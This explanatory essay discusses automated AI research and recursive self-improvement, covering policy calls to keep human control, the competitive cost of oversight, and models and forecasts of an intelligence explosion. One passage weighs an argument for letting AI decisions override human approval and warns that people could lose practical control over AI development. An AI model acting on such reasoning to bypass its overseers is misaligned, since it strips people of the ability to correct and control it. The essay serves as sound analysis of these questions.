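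In November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked for a more lasting commitment. He told a parliamentary committee that AI could soon improve itself "without human direction", as Self (2026) reports in *Burnham*. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and Burnham hopes for a G20 deal in 2027. In a transcript given by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he reads from a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute calls it highly uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement. The institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,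 calls for global action* (2026).

These proposals matter most if AI research can technically proceed without people, since otherwise many of them would not be needed to keep people involved. They also differ in how long the commitment should last. In a statement that Narayanan quotes, OpenAI opposes pursuing fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", and says the decision should depend on human control and democratic choice. Burnham's principle has no such condition. The two positions recommend much the same thing now, but they would recommend different things if safety methods became reliable.

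### Competition, cost and handing decisions over

Human oversight slows AI development by a larger proportion as AI speeds up the rest of the work. Suppose a company takes 12 weeks to build a new model and people take 2 weeks to review it. The review makes each cycle about 17% longer. If AI cuts the building time to 2 weeks, the same review doubles the length of the cycle, and a competitor that skips it can produce twice as many models in a year.

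A company that slows down alone may lose its lead without making the world much safer. Downes cites Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not produce the wider deliberation that is missing. Quartz, writing about an earlier essay by Amodei, describes companies in a commercial race and governments tempted by growth and military advantage, with no company in a position to police itself. A shared rule would reduce the disadvantage of being careful, and some company leaders seem to want one. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the heads of other large AI companies supported the call. However, supporting a slowdown in public is easier than delaying a model that is ready to sell.

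There is also a case for deliberately handing some decisions to AI. If an AI system makes better decisions than people do, requiring human approval causes delay and sometimes a worse result. Mowshowitz reads the Model Spec as requiring models to defer to people even as the models come to outperform them. On this reading, a model should warn a person about a bad decision and then let the person make it. Someone who cared only about the outcome could reasonably object to that rule.

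This case is stronger for some decisions than for others. A company can compare an AI's choices with people's when deciding, for example, which failing training runs to stop, and hand the job over once the AI does better. It can't build up the same kind of record for w. It could check how well an AI predicts the trade-off people would choose, but not whether that trade-off is the right one.

People might still delegate such choices, as voters do to a government, but they would need to be able to take them back. That would get harder if they stopped following the research closely enough to notice a mistake. In the statement Narayanan quotes, OpenAI similarly warns that people could lose practical control over AI development because they no longer understand the research they are supposed to oversee.

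## Forecasts: whether the constraints stop progress, slow it or give way

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Two months earlier, Nathan Lambert had predicted in Interconnects that progress would look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Both forecasts could come true, because AI could learn to do the work without people even if models don't improve exponentially.

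Cunningham and colleagues separate these questions by defining a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI alone is enough to keep speeding up AI progress while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay constant. A company with the same 1,000 human researchers every year could meet this definition and still need all of them. Progress could also slow down at a company that has no human researchers.

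### When improvement feeds on itself

Suppose AI does all of a company's research, and doubling the efficiency of its software lets the same chips do twice as much research. If the next doubling takes 1.8 times as much work as the last, it will take 0.9 times as long. If it takes 2.4 times as much work, it will take 1.2 times as long. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates in the first because the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty.

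Forethought expresses this with a number r, roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. The threshold is r = 1, and the time each doubling takes follows from the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p reflects diminishing returns to extra research labour. For a given r, a smaller p makes the doubling times change more gradually but does not change the threshold. The table uses a p of 1 and a starting doubling time of three months, Forethought's assumption about the recent pace.

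| Doubling | Months if r = 1.2 | Months if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2nd | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 3rd | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 4th | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 5th | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| 10th | 1.1 | 14.3 |
| All ten | 18.8 | 73.8 |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. They take a little over a year and a half in one case and about six years in the other. Progress below the threshold slows but never stops, and a thousandfold gain in six years on the same chips would still be extraordinary.

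If the faster series went on forever, it would fit infinitely many doublings into about 27 months. That can't happen, so in Forethought's model r falls as software approaches its limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies another obstacle, which is the time each cycle of the loop takes. Growth can't become infinite by a fixed date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. In the example, the 25th doubling would have to take less than six days, but training a new model from scratch takes about three months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that better algorithms could also shorten training runs and experiments. Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite, so ruling out infinite growth doesn't rule out an acceleration.

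### Are ideas getting harder to find too quickly?

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) recounts a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research effort was rising while research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms. Steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has needed more and more research.

But a better AI model adds to the amount of AI research, whereas a better crop variety doesn't add to the number of crop scientists. Bloom's results show how strong the drag can be, but not whether this feedback would overcome it. *From Grind to Grasp* also notes that progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if more people can work in parallel and build on shared results, as writing, printing and digital networks have allowed.

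To estimate r for AI, Forethought compared how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. It estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. This is midway between an estimate of eight months, which left out improvements made after pretraining, and one of about four, which included falling hardware costs. Software seemed to be improving faster than research effort was growing, which suggests an r above 1. But in one study of algorithms in general, close to half of the classes had hardly become more efficient over several decades.

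Forethought's later model used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for scarce experiment compute and for AI getting smarter. Both columns of the table are well within that range. The model gave about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, once AI had replaced all the human researchers.

### A calibration of the whole loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Cunningham and colleagues released in July 2026 and revised in September, breaks the loop into three links. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort makes algorithms more efficient. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

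(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate the last term at 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching between them would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

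The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That works out to about 9% a point, a little over half of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but that the gain per point has been rising.

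The 1 in the calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The paper also cites an estimate of ten times, which would lower the threshold to below 8% a point. The 9% would then exceed it, overturning the result. On the other hand, faster researchers don't speed up research by the same factor. Tadepalli used an equation in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55, so a fourfold gain in labour gives only about 2.1 times as much progress. That is about 5% a point, a third of the original threshold.

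Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, is more pessimistic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) cites the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. With the paper's other values, this would mean that AI had raised research productivity by only about 30–65% over those 16 points. That is far below what Anthropic's staff reported, but it overlaps with the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey. Much of the disagreement about the threshold may therefore be about which self-reported productivity estimates to believe.

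The most recent figures could change the answer again. Staff at Anthropic have informally raised their estimate of their productivity gain from four times to about twelve. If those estimates are accurate, and the index rose by fewer than about seven points while productivity tripled, the recent gain per point was above the original threshold.

### How an acceleration could fizzle

A loop can be above the threshold for a while and then fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues consider shortages of human labour, data, training compute, experiment compute and the inference compute needed to run AI researchers. They also consider two possibilities that depend on which abilities AI gains.

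AI may improve only some of the algorithms that a company needs. If training has two equally expensive stages and AI can make only the second cheaper, Amdahl's law limits the total saving to half. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. In either case, growth would speed up briefly, then slow until AI learned to improve the other algorithms.

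AI might also become much better at measurable research tasks without becoming much better at other work. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI requires only the abilities that improve algorithms, so AI research could accelerate while most of the economy changed slowly. But a narrow system might discover, say, a much more efficient way of learning, which would help with everything else.

Better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, which might keep progress accelerating even if software improvements alone could not. But growth could also become too expensive to finance, or meet political resistance. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

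In a note on the paper for METR, two of its authors say they don't consider the evidence for any of these obstacles "overwhelming" and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is a weaker claim than predicting one. If six independent obstacles each had a 15% chance of stopping an acceleration, there would be about a 62% chance that at least one would stop it, even though each one alone probably wouldn't.

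### What the forecasters expect

Lambert expects "lossy self-improvement", in which models become central to building their successors but friction uses up much of the gain. He argued again in September that the research AI can automate is too narrow, that additional agents contribute less and less, and that people still compete over money and chips. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) accepts that designing and running experiments may soon become ten times faster, but does not expect the same for forming hypotheses or building intuition. He sees AI help mainly as a way to maintain the present pace as each further step requires exponentially more resources.

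Lambert draws a comparison with AutoML, a field that tried to automate the choice of model designs and settings while he was a doctoral student. People were very excited about it, but it never changed his job. The comparison is only moderately helpful, because AutoML could search among options that people had defined but couldn't write code or run a whole investigation. Lambert expects language models to do more than AutoML did.

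Naam's case rests on data about costs and results. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises it as follows: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability brings a smaller speed-up, further acceleration takes exponentially more money and computing power, and progress had not yet accelerated. Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more.

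The rising amount of work needed for each advance is evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't rule out acceleration. In the series with r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 1.8 times as much work as the last, and progress still accelerates. To show that an acceleration will die out, a sceptic has to show that the work required grows faster than the amount AI can do.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said no one has proven that the loop can close without people. This is compatible with Clark's forecast, since an unproven outcome can still be more likely than not.

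Clark bases his forecast mainly on the trend. He told Axios that he expects progress to speed up further, if anything, and that AI may start to generate the ideas for its own improvement, which until now have had to come from people. In October, Clark (2026) called it evident in *Import AI 477* that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". Clark has a stake in Anthropic, whose value depends on such expectations, and Axios described the company's announcements at the time as partly a positioning exercise. Anthropic's own essay on the subject says that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable".

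AI went from poor to excellent in mathematics within a few years because computers could check its answers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, argues that AI research has the same advantage. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work lies in defining a measure that a model can't exploit. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures of general ability already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

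Patel also argues that better data need not come from experts in each subject. A study he commissioned found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did, and the main improvements in data were filtering and synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can work on themselves. This argument is convincing for pretraining but less so for post-training, where AI companies still pay specialists a great deal. Lambert's point that a more accurate model may not be more useful also applies to Patel's measures.

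### Assumptions behind the disagreement

CSET brought together AI company staff, academics, officials and forecasters in July 2025 to discuss such disagreements. Its report, published in January 2026, found that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. It describes four:

| Model | Pace of progress | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
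| Explosion | Accelerates as AI removes one bottleneck after another | Falls towards zero |
| Fizzle | Levels off fairly early | Shrinks as AI does more |
| Amdahl's law | Stays manageable | People do the parts AI can't |
| Expanding pie | May be very fast | People keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do |

In the model in the last row, research could speed up enormously and still depend on people, because progress would keep creating tasks for them.

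Optimists and sceptics disagree partly about whether the tasks AI has already taken over resemble those that remain. If they do, each automated task helps to automate the next. But if AI has taken over tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check, fast progress only means that it reaches the harder ones sooner. The two sides can therefore interpret the same results in opposite ways. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could see a lack of general intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software tools and expect performance to catch up once the tools improved.

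Participants also disagreed about whether an AI that could do AI research would be good at much else. This depends partly on how many examples it needs to learn a new task and how often it has to wait for one real-world experiment before planning the next. An AI that learned from a few examples could move into other fields soon after automating AI research, while one that needed a lot of new data for each field would leave governments some time to respond.

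CSET warns that new evidence may not settle these questions in advance, since both camps can explain results that seem to go against them. It still recommends tracking how companies divide their research spending, whom they hire, and whether people keep having to take on new kinds of tasks. The last would help distinguish the expanding pie from an explosion, which fast progress alone can't do.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

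A pilot survey published by METR in August 2025 asked about the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Experts gave a median chance of 20% that this growth would be three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. METR's later estimate of a doubling at Anthropic isn't directly comparable, because it covers test scores at one company. The 8% forecast now looks low, though neither forecast has been proven wrong.

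*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years, has done well so far. Mowshowitz estimates that the measured acceleration is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, agreed that AI research would become automatable but expected this to take longer, and considered some of the scenario's assumptions very generous. The scenario has been closer than the review on the early speed-up, but its later and much more dramatic steps remain untested.

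Naam claimed in September 2026, about six weeks before METR's assessment, that progress showed no sign of accelerating. Much of METR's evidence came from unpublished data, so Naam could reasonably have reached a different conclusion from public scores. The claim now looks doubtful, though METR's lowest estimate, 1.1, would be almost consistent with it.

Lambert's prediction is harder to judge because "linear" depends on the scale. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, so a straight line on the index represents exponential growth in effective compute. METR's finding means that the line at Anthropic has become about twice as steep. One such change doesn't show that progress has stopped being linear, and Lambert had expected a huge step in 2026. If the line got steeper again in 2027 and 2028, the prediction would be hard to defend.

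*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that every feedback loop eventually meets a limit. For example, better chips speed up the software that designs chips, without causing runaway progress. A doubling at one company is consistent with this argument, which leaves open how far AI will get before it meets its limit.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. Naam acknowledges that they have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, while Lambert recalls that the main dangers people warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted. Forecasts about productivity can also be hard to check. In a podcast that Lambert discusses, the AI researcher Charlie O'Neill expected AI to take 5–10 years to make AI researchers ten times as productive, while John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected it to take about two years. Anthropic's staff already claim a slightly larger gain, so either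 both forecasts were far too slow or the staff mean something different by productivity.

The doubling also doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold, because a loop with r at 0.8 can also produce a large speed-up when AI first takes over research, before progress begins to slow. Cotra's calculation that superintelligence could arrive within a year assumes that the acceleration compounds. Anthropic's chip supply has not stayed constant, and if Tadepalli is right that additional experiment compute explains much of the acceleration, the part that AI could sustain alone is smaller than METR's figure suggests.

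### What would change their minds

Lambert says he would expect something less predictable if he saw "foundational, imagination-based AI breakthroughs". Thousands of agents making rapid progress on measurable problems would not be enough, because he attributes such progress mostly to companies using more computing power to run their models. He allows that the leading laboratories may already have made such breakthroughs without publishing them.

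Naam also says breakthroughs could change the outlook, and asks for better data. His case depends on the strength of the loop, so evidence that each new model raises research productivity by much more than he estimates would count against it. Cunningham and colleagues say the loop's strength is arguably the most important thing to measure. They ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

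The same figures could weaken the argument made by Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, which holds only if software improves faster than research effort grows. Research effort now includes a rapidly growing amount of AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If gains in software efficiency did not speed up to match such growth, Davidson and his colleagues would have to lower their estimate of r.

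To answer Hassabis's doubt, an AI system would have to develop a successor model from first idea to finished product without anyone choosing, checking or repairing anything. Clark did not tell Axios what would lower his estimate, but his forecast has a deadline. If AI missed it, that would not necessarily show that it lacked the ability, because companies or governments might have decided to keep people involved. To test the forecast fairly, a company would have to record how often those people changed the system's decisions, and whether the changes made the next model better.
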